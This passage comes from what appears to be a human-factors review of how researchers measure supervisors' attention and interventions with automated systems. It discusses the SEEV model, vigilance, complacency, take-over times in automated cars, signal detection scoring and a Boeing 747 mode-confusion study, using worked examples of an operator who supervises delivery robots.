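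Senders's rule also has a more basic limitation for supervision, because it concerns tracking a signal that fluctuates all the time, whereas Robot 4's fault is a single event with an eight-second window. An operator who glances at its video every ten seconds has an 80% chance of looking during that window, even if ten seconds is the interval the rule gives for that video. The rule also ignores how serious a missed event would be, which Jaime Carbonell's queueing model takes into account. In this model, every look at one instrument postpones a look at the others, and the ideal observer always chooses the instrument with the greatest risk. That risk depends on how serious it would be to miss a problem and on the problem's probability, which grows with the time since the last look.

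### The SEEV model

SEEV, the most widely used of the newer models, stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. They write it as

P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person will look at an area of interest. S is the salience of an event there, such as a flashing warning. EF is the effort of moving the gaze to the area, EX is how often the person expects something to change there, and V is the value of the information. The lower-case letters are the weights given to each factor.

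In the NASA software, an analyst rates salience from 1, for a change that doesn't make the display brighter, to 4, for flashing. The program calculates effort by dividing the angle from the current point of gaze by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. For expectancy, the analyst chooses none, low, moderate or high, which the program converts to 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1. The program calculates an area's value by multiplying each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task and adding up the results. In an example by Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8, and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5.

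Suppose an analyst did this for three of our operator's areas as robot 4 neared the road, with all the weights at 1 and nothing flashing. The results might be as follows. The last column divides each score by the total, so the shares add up to 100%.

| Area | Expectancy | Value | Effort | Score | Predicted share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 4's video | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 65% |
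| Map | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 31% |
| Robot 2's video | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4% |

These figures depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. If she rated the expectancy for robot 4 as moderate instead of high, its share would fall from 65% to 57%, and an operator who had looked at it too little according to the first rating might then be close to the standard.

An analyst can choose the weights by judgement or adjust them until the model matches recorded eye movements. Adjusting them makes the model better at predicting where people look, but it also builds people's mistakes into the weights, so the analyst can't use the model to show that people look in the right places. For a normative baseline, it makes more sense to set the weights in advance and leave out salience, since a flashing battery icon attracts the eye without being any more important. It is less clear whether to leave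 out effort. Moving the eyes does take time, but an operator who ignores robot 4 because its video is in an awkward corner is still making a mistake.

*N-SEEV* (Steelman-Allen, McCarley and colleagues, 2009) extends the model to predict how many eye movements a person will make before looking at a new signal. That number can be compared with a time budget. If the model predicts 12 eye movements before our operator looks at robot 4, and each takes half a second including the fixation, she will have two of her eight seconds left. *A Real-Time Measurement Model of Attention-Allocation Level* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns SEEV into a measure of how pilots allocate attention. Wickens (2015) describes a related model that applies the same idea of attractiveness to switching between tasks. An eye tracker may not detect such a switch if both tasks use the same display.

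### Attention over time

An operator may follow an ideal pattern at the start of a shift and drift away from it later. The vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they work on a task. According to Mumaw and Billman, it can appear within 15 minutes. Sharpe (2025) argues in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that attention declines quickly in fields from aviation to healthcare, regardless of people's expertise or motivation, so designers should work around the limit instead of relying on training or willpower.

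Most of the classic evidence comes from dull laboratory tasks, such as watching a clock hand for an occasional double jump. Cabrall reviewed how well such tasks match driving and found no agreement on what counts as a signal in ordinary driving, which makes a decrement hard to predict or even define. Supervising an automated car is closer to the laboratory tasks, because signals are rare and can come at any time and place, and the driver has to respond quickly after a long, monotonous wait.

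To measure the decrement, researchers spread staged failures evenly over a session and compare early and late performance. They also need to count false alarms. Suppose that in the first half hour an operator stops 90% of the robots that are heading into danger and 30% of those that aren't. In the last half hour the figures are 70% and 10%. She is missing three times as many dangerous cases, but her sensitivity (d′) is 1.81 in both periods, so she can tell the cases apart as well as before. She has become less willing to stop a robot. Changing the instructions might fix that, whereas a real loss of sensitivity would call for shorter shifts.

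Gouraud (2017) distinguishes this decline from complacency, which comes from working with a highly reliable machine. The two are easy to confuse, because an operator who has watched for three hours without incident has had time both to tire and to learn that nothing happens. Giving her a rest might help to separate them, since a break should restore her attention but wouldn't make her trust the robots any less. (Approval fatigue, in which people grow careless about approving an AI agent's requests, may involve both.)

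### The dispute over complacency

In the early 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues had people do some tasks in a flight simulation while automation handled another. People were worse at detecting the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The researchers attributed this to complacency, meaning that people came to trust the automation and stopped checking it properly.

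Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that poor detection alone isn't evidence of complacency. Looking at a reliable system takes time away from other tasks, so the best strategy may be to look at it rarely, even though that means missing some failures. They argued that complacency should mean looking less often than the best strategy requires.

Suppose a robot develops a silent fault once in 1,000 hours, each fault gives the operator eight seconds to act, and each missed fault costs $5,000. Never looking would cost an average of $5 an hour. If each look costs one cent in lost work, looking every eight seconds would catch every fault and cost $4.50 an hour, slightly less than never looking. Now suppose a software update halves the fault rate. Never looking then costs only $2.50 an hour and becomes the best strategy, so the ideal operator's detection rate falls from 100% to zero without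 any complacency. Real operators can do better by looking mainly at crossings, but a low detection rate still doesn't prove that they are doing anything wrong.

To tell whether people are complacent in a particular case, researchers need to record how often they look at the automated task, because detection rates don't show this. Researchers also need to know how often the automation fails, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much each look harms the other tasks. From these they can calculate the best rate of looking, ideally before they see anyone's data. People who look less often than that may be complacent. Researchers would also benefit from knowing what people believe about the automation. If a person believes her system fails once in 1,000 hours when it really fails once in 100, she may look too rarely and still be dividing her attention sensibly given that belief. The experimenter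 could then change the failure rate or either kind of harm and see whether people adjust.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) calculated the best sampling strategy for a multi-task flight simulation and applied it to data from an earlier experiment. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People working with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the others, which fits the earlier experiment's finding. But they became more efficient over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson argue is inconsistent with complacency. If trust built up by a reliable machine were the cause, monitoring should get worse with experience. The argument is fair, but people could have arrived already inclined to trust automation and then slowly corrected themselves.

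*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Their detection of failures hardly varied with reliability, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays. Complacency doesn't easily explain this, because it should have made them neglect the most reliable display. Whether an equal division was ideal depends on the baseline. If every failure mattered equally, they probably should have watched the least reliable display more, because it failed six times as often as the most reliable one. If the best strategy didn't depend on reliability, as in Bagheri and Jamieson's model, an equal division would have been right.

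Participants in this experiment also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm draws attention to itself, but a person catches a miss only if she checks without being prompted. Studies of complacency should therefore report the two kinds of failure separately.

### One person, many machines

When one person supervises several robots, researchers also want to know how many she can handle. The usual estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to spend with it before she can leave it again. The number of robots she can manage, known as fan-out, is then

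fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, fan-out is (60 + 15) / 15 = 5. While one robot works alone for 60 seconds, the operator helps the other four for 15 seconds each, moving straight from one to the next, so no robot has to wait.

In practice she can manage fewer. The formula assumes she switches instantly, but she has to decide which robot needs her and work out what it is doing. If that takes five seconds, each robot takes 20 seconds of her time instead of 15, and 75 / 20 is only 3.75. With four robots, each one waits five seconds per cycle, and with five, each waits 25 seconds. Five robots get no more work done than four, because the extra waiting cancels out the fifth robot's contribution.

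The formula also assumes that the robots take turns. If neglect and interaction times instead vary at random (following exponential distributions) around averages of 60 and 15 seconds, each of five robots waits about 19 seconds on average each time it needs help, even with no switching time. The operator is still idle 20% of the time, because sometimes three robots need her at once and sometimes none do. A 19-second wait is only a nuisance for a robot stuck at a gate, but robot 4 would be waiting in the road. Neglect time also depends on what performance the researcher considers acceptable. A robot that usually works alone for an hour may still have faults that leave only eight seconds to act.

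*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) found that predicting how a team of robots would perform required a measure of how the operator divided her attention among the robots, in addition to measures of interaction and neglect.

In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2010) tracked operators' attention without an eye tracker. Operators in their simulation had eight minutes to send robots into a building, collect as many objects as possible and get the robots out again. They could deal with only one robot at a time, so their choices of robot gave a record of their attention. Sixteen people managed teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight. Operators could have avoided the drop by leaving some robots idle, but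 only three did. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get them out.

The researchers then used a computer model to search for the best order for attending to eight robots. The model predicted that operators who followed this order would score almost three points more. In a second experiment, 12 people each managed eight robots in three ways, choosing which robot to attend to themselves, choosing with the model's recommendations, or letting the computer choose. Scores did not differ significantly, and if anything they were lowest when the computer chose. With only 12 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, especially because the reported test treats each person's three scores as if they came from different people.

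The result was disappointing partly because operators spent 1.6 seconds longer on each interaction when the computer chose the robot. They hadn't selected it themselves, so they sometimes had to work out what was going on. The researchers had built the model on the assumption that changing the order of attention would leave interaction times unchanged. A computer upgrade also upset the model's predictions by accidentally making the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for one of the operators' tasks from 20 seconds to 15. Once the researchers put the observed times into the model, its predictions for the computer-controlled condition were reasonably accurate.

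Operators reported a lower workload when the computer chose, but eight of the 12 liked that version least, and eight preferred recommendations they could ignore. When they chose for themselves, they agreed with the model only about half the time, compared with 30% for random choices. A researcher who used the model as the standard for good attention would have rated theirs as poor, although they collected at least as many points as when they followed the model almost perfectly.

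## Measuring whether supervisors intervene correctly and in time

Our operator may look at robot 4's video, see the van and understand the danger, but she still has to stop the robot. Her button press is easy to record, but the record shows only when she pressed it, not why she took as long as she did, whether the robot needed stopping, or what it would have done if she had left it alone.

### Noticing, deciding, acting and stabilising

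A supervisor who intervenes has to notice a problem, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the situation. Researchers try to record a time for each stage. They can time noticing from the person's first look at the hazard or first surprised expression on a video of their face. They can't observe a decision directly, so they usually time the first purposeful movement instead, such as a hand moving towards a button. The system's log records when the person acts. A car is stable again when its speed and position in the lane have returned to what is normal for that driver. For our operator, the last stage ends when robot 4 is moving safely again and she has gone back to watching the others.

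Suppose three operators meet the same van. The table shows how many seconds after its appearance they reach each stage.

| Stage | Timestamp | Julia | Karim | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First look at the van | 5.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deciding | Hand starts to move | 5.7 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| Acting | Presses robot 4's stop button | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Stabilising | Robot 4 moving safely, operator watching the others | 20 | 20 | 45 |

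All three have a reaction time of 6.4 seconds, but that number alone would not show how their responses differed. Julia was looking elsewhere, Karim saw the van at once but took almost five seconds to decide that it mattered, and Lena stopped robot 3 by mistake and then had to restart it.

Definitions of the stages vary. In *Driver intervention performance assessment as a key aspect of L3–L4 automated vehicles*, Rodak, Budziszewski and colleagues (2021) define take-over time as the time from the car's request until the driver intervenes or switches off the automation. They measure decision time from when the driver detects a silent failure to when the driver decides to switch off the automation, and control stabilisation time until the driver has fully regained control.

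Drivers don't always go through the stages of taking over in order. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, studied drivers on a test track and on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver in the back seat. After a take-over request, drivers on average looked at the instrument panel within 0.7 seconds, put their hands on the wheel after 1.2 to 2.2 seconds and switched off the automation after 2.9 to 4.1 seconds. The slowest took 8.7 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and 11.6 seconds to switch off the automation. On public roads, about 5% switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead, and drivers' attention to the road took 15 seconds to return to the level of ordinary driving. A researcher who recorded only when drivers switched off the automation would have counted all these drivers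 as back in control too early.

### Fast but poor interventions

A driver can respond quickly but badly, for example by wrenching the wheel. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on taking over from automated cars and report that drivers given very little time can take over quickly but poorly because they overreact. They found 38 different measures of take-over quality and no agreed standard, which makes studies hard to compare and can even lead to opposite conclusions.

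One common measure is the minimum time to collision. At any moment, the time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if neither changed speed or direction, and researchers record the lowest value. A high minimum suggests a comfortable margin, but a driver can achieve one by braking abruptly, which is unpleasant for passengers and may be dangerous if another car is close behind, so it makes sense to report how harsh the braking and steering were as well. Rodak and colleagues also recommend combining measures, including trained observers' ratings of the whole take-over on a standard scale.

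Researchers also need to ask whether the supervisor chose the right kind of intervention. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes several that fall short of shutting a system down. A driver whose car is parking itself might pause it while small children walk past, take the wheel briefly, or tell the car to keep further from a tree. Similarly, our operator could pause robot 4 until the lane is clear, steer it across by hand, or instruct it to treat the hidden lane as occupied. All three would prevent a collision, but steering by hand would take her attention away from five other robots for much longer. Herrmann defines these interventions as temporary, with the automation resuming afterwards, so a full assessment would also record whether and when the operator handed control back.

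### Telling failures from normal operation

The operator can also make the wrong decision quickly and carry it out perfectly. At each crossing, the robot is either heading into danger or not, and she either stops it or doesn't. Researchers can therefore score her decisions with the same signal detection measures they use for beliefs about a system. Here, the hit rate is the share of failures she stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal crossings she interrupts.

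Suppose she stops 80% of the robots that are heading into danger and 10% of those that aren't. Then

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

c = −½ [z(0.80) + z(0.10)] = −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = +0.22

Her sensitivity of about 2.1 means she distinguishes the two kinds of crossing fairly well, and her small positive bias means she is slightly reluctant to intervene.

Even so, most of her interventions may be unnecessary. If one crossing in 100 is a failure, 10,000 crossings include 100 failures, of which she stops 80, and 9,900 normal crossings, of which she interrupts 990. Only about 7% of her 1,070 interventions are warranted. A manager who saw only that percentage might conclude that she can't tell a failure from normal operation, when it is low because failures are rare.

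*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy and unfairness. Laws in many places call for effective oversight of high-risk systems, and Langer and colleagues argue that this requires both reliable detection of errors and effective intervention. Their approach depends on knowing which outputs were wrong. That is often possible for inaccuracy, but unfairness may be visible only across many decisions. If a system rejects too many older applicants, for instance, there may be no single rejection that an overseer clearly should have stopped.

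Continuous supervision poses a similar difficulty, because the researcher has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose the operator makes 20 needless stops in a shift with 200 normal crossings. Her false-alarm rate is 10% per crossing, but it is 1% if the researcher divides the shift into 2,000 ten-second periods. With the same 80% hit rate, her d′ rises from 2.1 to 3.2, although she has done nothing differently. Values of d′ from two studies are comparable only if the researchers divided the task in the same way.

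### How costs set the threshold

Signal detection theory can also show how ready to intervene the operator ought to be. If a needless stop costs F and a missed failure costs M, she should stop a robot whenever

probability of failure > F / (F + M)

Suppose a needless stop costs $5 in delay. If a missed failure costs $500 on average, she should intervene whenever the chance of failure is above 5/505, or about 1%. The table shows what an ideal operator with her sensitivity (2.12) would do for three costs of a missed failure, if one crossing in 100 is a failure and the usual assumptions of signal detection theory hold.

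| Cost of a missed failure | Stop if chance of failure is above | Failures stopped | Normal crossings interrupted | Interventions that are warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9% | 49% | 2% | 24% |
| $500 | 1% | 86% | 15% | 6% |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 98% | 51% | 2% |

At $500, our operator should be slightly more willing to intervene than she is now, even though most of her interventions are already unnecessary. At $50, she should let about half the failures happen. At $5,000, she should stop half the robots, which suggests the employer needs safer robots or different routes rather than a more vigilant operator.

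The consequences of missed and needless interventions are hard to estimate, particularly when people could get hurt. A needless stop can be expensive or dangerous. For example, a robot that halts in the middle of a lane may cause the accident the operator was trying to prevent. But any judgement that a supervisor intervenes too much or too little depends on assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, and researchers should state those assumptions before they look at the results.

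### Correct but too late

The operator has a time budget of eight seconds. If she presses the button after nine, robot 4 will already be in the lane, so a researcher should count the case as a miss even though her decision was right. If she stops 80 of 100 failing robots but 15 of the stops come too late, her hit rate is 65% rather than 80%, and her d′ falls from 2.1 to 1.7.

An average response time can hide late interventions. A supervisor who takes two seconds on three occasions and 14 seconds on a fourth averages five seconds, well within the time budget, but has let one robot in four into the road. Reports are more informative if they give the proportion of interventions made within the budget and the time left in each case, which Rodak and colleagues call the remaining action time.

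Studies of automated cars usually measure the time budget differently, from the take-over request to the moment when the car would hit the obstacle or reach another limit of the system. The driver can't use all of that time to respond, because the car needs some of it to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h issues a request seven seconds, or 233 metres, before it would hit a stationary vehicle. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs 69 metres to stop, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to start braking. At a gentler 4 m/s² it needs 139 metres, which leaves 2.8 seconds. Steering round the vehicle may allow more time if the next lane is free. A seven-second budget in these studies is therefore considerably shorter by the definition used for robot 4.

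### How long drivers take to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest synthesis of take-over times. It covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants and 520 average take-over times, one for each experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what affects take-over time.

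| Difference between conditions | Change in average take-over time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device, instead of no task | +0.29 s |

People responded about 1.4 seconds faster to requests that used sound or vibration than to purely visual ones, though this comparison is based on five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

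Drivers who had more time to take over took longer to do so, probably because they used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. A take-over time can therefore be long because the driver was careful, or short because there was an emergency. The way researchers calculate averages may also explain part of the relationship. Studies have left out drivers who never responded before the collision, since they have no take-over time. If eight drivers respond after an average of three seconds and two never respond, the reported average is three seconds. With more time, some of the slow drivers would have responded before the collision and raised the average.

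The meta-analysis has other limits. It covers how fast people took over but not how well, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Researchers also defined the start of a take-over differently. Many used the point at which the driver had turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%, while others accepted any input. The slowest responses matter more for safety than the average. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (r = 0.82), but they warn that their results can't show what time budget is safe.

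Liang and colleagues address that question more directly. Experiments commonly use a budget of seven seconds, but the studies they list recommend budgets from five to 15 seconds. In ten of these studies, the take-over took about 2.7 seconds, and the recommended budget exceeded the take-over time by an average of six seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that the best margin may be two to three times the take-over time. However, eight of the ten studies recommended the longest budget they had tested, or a longer one, so the six-second margin may partly reflect which budgets researchers tested.

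Liang and colleagues also propose that outcomes follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly getting worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. Several studies provide good support for part of this, showing that very short budgets are harmful and that extra time eventually stops helping. But the curve itself is a hypothesis that they have not fitted to data.

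Take-over times from real cars are also inconclusive. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs recorded by four manufacturers, averaging only 1.14 seconds, but people testing a car for its manufacturer are likely to be alert and used to taking over. Pipkorn's drivers needed around three or four seconds, but they had to hold down two buttons for about 0.6 seconds to switch off the automation, a safeguard against doing so by accident.

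### How long drivers need to understand the road

A driver can take the wheel in two or three seconds and still not know what is around the car. Lu (2020), in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*, tested how long people need to learn this. Thirty-four people watched traffic clips lasting between one and 20 seconds, then placed the cars on a diagram where they had been. They judged the number of cars more accurately after longer clips, but the improvement levelled off at between seven and 12 seconds.

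In a second experiment, 32 people watched similar clips, some of which showed a car ahead slowing to a standstill. They had to choose between doing nothing, braking, and swerving left or right. Even with nine seconds to watch, they chose correctly in only 75% of the dangerous situations. In one-second clips, the hazard ahead kept people from looking in the mirror, so they knew less about the traffic behind them when they might need to change lanes.

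A driver on the road may need more or less time than these times suggest. Participants were already looking at the screen when each clip began, whereas a real driver may have to put down a phone first. But participants also had to remember the position of every car, and a driver may only need to know whether one lane is free. The results still show that having hands on the wheel is a poor test of readiness.

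Lu also tried giving drivers an earlier warning. In a simulator, 41 people approached pedestrian crossings in an automated car. In one condition, they got a request to monitor the road 12 seconds before the crossing, and a take-over request followed only if pedestrians stepped out. In the other, they got only the take-over request, five seconds before they would have hit someone. With the earlier warning, people looked at the road sooner, took over better and reported a lower workload. This is good evidence for warning people early, but it doesn't show that two requests are better than one early one, because drivers who got both had about seven more seconds to prepare.

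### With and without a prompt

When the car issues no take-over request, it isn't always clear when to start timing the driver's response. In Pipkorn's test-track experiments, a car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary object that had already been briefly visible. Timing from when the object was first visible would give longer response times than timing from the lane change.

Pipkorn examined the experiment in which 28% of drivers crashed into an object they had been looking at. The 76 drivers had been supervising an assisted-driving system and got no warning from the car. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage of the response. Some drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, which should have saved them the time needed to grasp it, but they didn't start steering any earlier. When the object was larger, drivers looked surprised earlier but again didn't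 steer any earlier. These results suggest that the delay came mainly from deciding to act, rather than from seeing the object or reaching for the wheel.

In another experiment, drivers met the same situation after using an automated system that asked them to take over either 9 or 18 seconds before they would have reached the object. None crashed. When asked 18 seconds ahead, they tended to start braking before the object came into view. In a third experiment, 17 people took over before a simulated roadworks zone. All got through without hitting a cone, and they drove much as they did when they had driven manually throughout.

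Pipkorn therefore could not confirm the severe delays and poor driving that simulator studies had reported after automated driving. One likely reason is that the typical simulator study issued the request to take over just as the obstacle appeared. Drivers coming out of automation had to put their hands back on the wheel while the obstacle approached, but drivers in the comparison group already had their hands on it. Some of the apparent effect of automation on people's minds may have been the time it takes to move their hands. Pipkorn avoided this by issuing the request before the obstacle became visible.

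But the test-track studies also differed from the simulator studies in other ways. Drivers had nine to 18 seconds rather than seven or less, and they felt real motion and faced real risk. Drivers in the roadworks experiment had also practised the manoeuvre beforehand. Pipkorn acknowledges that the studies can't separate these explanations and suggests running the same experiment in a simulator and on a track. All her participants worked for Volvo Cars, but not on automated driving.

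The comparison between 28% and zero doesn't show how many crashes a warning alone would have prevented, because the drivers who got a request also had a different kind of system and different responsibilities. They had also switched the automation off before they met the object, so they knew they were driving. The comparison is still strong evidence that a clear, early handover works better than expecting people to notice a rare failure by themselves.

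### Too few failures to be sure

Seventeen successes out of 17 sounds conclusive, but a small number of tests can't rule out a substantial failure rate. Suppose our operator catches ten staged failures out of ten. If her true miss rate were 26%, she would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The result therefore rules out only miss rates above about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. In general, after n successes and no misses, the upper limit is

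1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large. For the 17 drivers at the roadworks it is 16%. Showing that a miss rate is below 5% takes 59 successes in a row, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. A single miss raises the first figure from 59 tests to 93.

Sensitivity calculated from a few failures is just as uncertain. If the operator catches eight out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for her hit rate runs from 44% to 97%. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, her d′ could be between about 1.1 and 3.2. If she catches all ten, the formula gives an infinite d′, so researchers have to lower the hit rate slightly to get a finite value. False-alarm rates are much easier to measure, because a false alarm can occur on any normal crossing.

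Pooling results across operators helps estimate their average miss rate but says little about any one operator. If 59 operators each catch one staged failure, the researcher can be fairly confident that the average miss rate in similar operators is below 5%, but a few of the 59 could still miss failures much more often than the rest.

### After the first failure

Showing each person several failures yields more data, but people who have met one failure expect another. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people took over about a second faster the second time than the first. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition, so the overall average take-over time of 2.72 seconds probably underestimates how long a first take-over takes.

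*Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) describes a test in which 96 drivers made 12 runs along a test track with the automation on. On some runs they texted or watched a video. Each driver got only one surprise, on the seventh run, when either the car drifted out of its lane or a vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a much slower one. The car gave no alert. The experimenters then told the drivers that no more surprises were planned.

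The drivers became more careful anyway. The share of time they spent looking away from the road fell by 3.2 percentage points, and by eight points when they had a video to watch. The odds that a driver had their hands off the wheel for most of a run fell by about half. Every driver got a surprise, so the study had no comparison group. But drivers usually relax as they get used to a reliable system, so the surprise is the most likely explanation for the change.

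People may become more alert after seeing a system fail, so researchers can report responses to the first failure separately from later ones and treat them as the best guide to ordinary use. They can also spread failures over weeks of normal work, which weakens this effect but takes far longer. Varying the type of failure stops people from watching only for the type they saw last, although they may still become more alert in general.

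### What would have happened otherwise

In 13 cases in the study by Russell and colleagues, the driver had not reacted when the experimenter stepped in after six seconds. Those drivers might have reacted a second later or not at all. The researchers recorded their times as "at least six seconds" and used a statistical method for incomplete observations, which is much better than leaving them out. Several other drivers didn't brake for the slow vehicle and let the cruise control handle it. If the cruise control could do so safely, not braking was reasonable, and scoring every failure to brake as a miss would have been wrong.

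In everyday use this problem affects nearly every intervention. When our operator stops robot 4 at the kerb, no one can find out whether it would have met a car. Counting her interventions doesn't help much. In the earlier example, she intervened 1,070 times in 10,000 crossings. If a software update halved the number of failures from 100 to 50, she would still intervene about 1,035 times, only 3% less often, because nearly all her interventions are needless stops. If she instead became more cautious and interrupted 15% of normal crossings rather than 10%, the count would rise by almost half with no change in the robots. Counts of disengagements, which are occasions when a person or the system switches off a car's automation, similarly reflect the drivers' caution and the difficulty of the roads as well as the quality of the automation.

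To find out which interventions were warranted, researchers need to simulate what would have happened without them. They can rebuild the scene from robot 4's log, remove the operator's command and let the simulated robot continue. They need to run the scene many times because other road users may behave differently each time. If the robot and a car end up in the lane together in 40 of 1,000 reruns, the chance of failure was about 4%. If a missed failure costs $500 and a needless stop costs $5, the stop was justified, even though 960 of the reruns ended harmlessly.

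The reruns should reflect what the operator could have known. She couldn't see whether a car was coming behind the van, so the simulation should include a car only as often as cars normally use that lane. If it always included the car that happened to be there that day, her score would depend on luck.

Simulating only the crossings where she intervened would leave out the failures she missed. Suppose twenty robots start to cross unsafely. She stops ten, and the other ten happen to get across before a car arrives. All her interventions were warranted and there were no collisions, but she caught only half the failures. Researchers therefore also need to simulate a sample of the crossings where she did nothing, concentrating on difficult ones because failures are rare.

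The results depend on the accuracy of the simulation, which has to use the software version the robot was running at the time and realistic models of how drivers and pedestrians react to a robot in the road. Researchers can test the simulation on crossings where nobody intervened, by starting it a few seconds before the robot reached the kerb and comparing its predictions with what the robot and the traffic did. But most of those crossings will be uneventful, and a simulation that predicts them well may still be wrong about the few in which the operator had a reason to intervene.

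## Experiments in which the measures disagree

A person can do well on one part of supervision and fail on another, which researchers can discover only by measuring both in the same person. Two experiments did this, one with airline pilots and one with drivers. In both, many people looked directly at the problem but acted too late or not at all. A third experiment, in which people watched simulated cars and drones, relied on ratings instead. Its measures agreed partly because they covered much the same thing.

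### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Mode confusion affects airline pilots as well as drivers. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk from his time at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) asked whether pilots become confused because they scan their displays poorly or because they don't know how the system behaves. The two causes call for different training.

Researchers from Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois had 20 pilots fly for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator that didn't move. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, and they flew no other type of aircraft. They used real airline checklists, and someone in another location played air traffic control. The researchers staged events that included a late change of runway, false mode indications on the display, and the disappearance of the marker that guides the aircraft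 down to the runway. They recorded what the pilots did and where they looked, and after the flight tested their understanding of the automation.

Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) published the results, and Mumaw and Billman later described one event in detail. During cruise, the aircraft was in VNAV ALT (vertical navigation, altitude) mode, in which it would not start descending at the planned point. It had to be in another mode, VNAV PTH, to do that. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that it was. Of the other 16, nine looked at the VNAV ALT indication but did not change the mode, which suggests that the remaining seven never looked at it. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

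A researcher with only the eye-tracking data might have concluded that those nine pilots were monitoring the mode. The control inputs alone would have shown that 16 pilots failed, but not that they failed in at least two ways.

| Part of supervision | Evidence | Result for the nine who looked |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Questions about the modes after the flight | Probably failed, but it isn't clear how |
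| Prediction | Surprise when the aircraft stayed level | Failed in many pilots, probably including some of the nine |
| Attention | Eye tracker | Gaze held |
| Intervention | Mode at the planned point of descent | Failed |

The nine may not have taken in what the display said, or they may have read it correctly without knowing that the aircraft would stay level in that mode. Mumaw and Billman leave both possibilities open, even though Mumaw helped to run the experiment. In the terms used here, the pilots lacked either knowledge of the aircraft's present state or a good mental model of its modes. The data therefore point towards representation but don't show which kind of knowledge was missing. (If a pilot's mind was elsewhere, attention failed too.)

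The knowledge test was meant to help with this. Sarter and her colleagues concluded that gaps in pilots' understanding of complex modes had contributed to the failures, as had displays that made the automation hard to follow. That conclusion is about the group, so explaining an individual failure would require comparing that pilot's answer about VNAV ALT with what the pilot did.

Even then, a correct answer would be hard to interpret, because the test came after the flight. A pilot who had just watched the aircraft fly past its descent point had received a strong hint about what VNAV ALT does. A wrong answer would be more informative, because a pilot who couldn't explain the mode after that experience almost certainly couldn't have explained it during the cruise.

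The VNAV ALT event is probably a better test than the false mode indications. If the display showed a false mode while the aircraft flew normally, a pilot might look at it, check the speed and altitude, and reasonably decide that no action was needed. In the VNAV ALT event, the problem was real, and the aircraft's failure to descend confirmed it.

It is harder to say how often pilots would make this mistake on an ordinary flight. With 20 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 56% to 94%. The pilots knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more alert than usual, but they also had to handle a series of problems in one hour. The other pilot in the cockpit was acting as an experimenter. On a real flight that pilot might have noticed the mode, so a rate measured in individual pilots may overstate how often a crew would miss it.

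### Drivers who watched the obstacle

The pilots had to interpret an abbreviation. In the Volvo test-track experiments, the problem was an object lying in the road.

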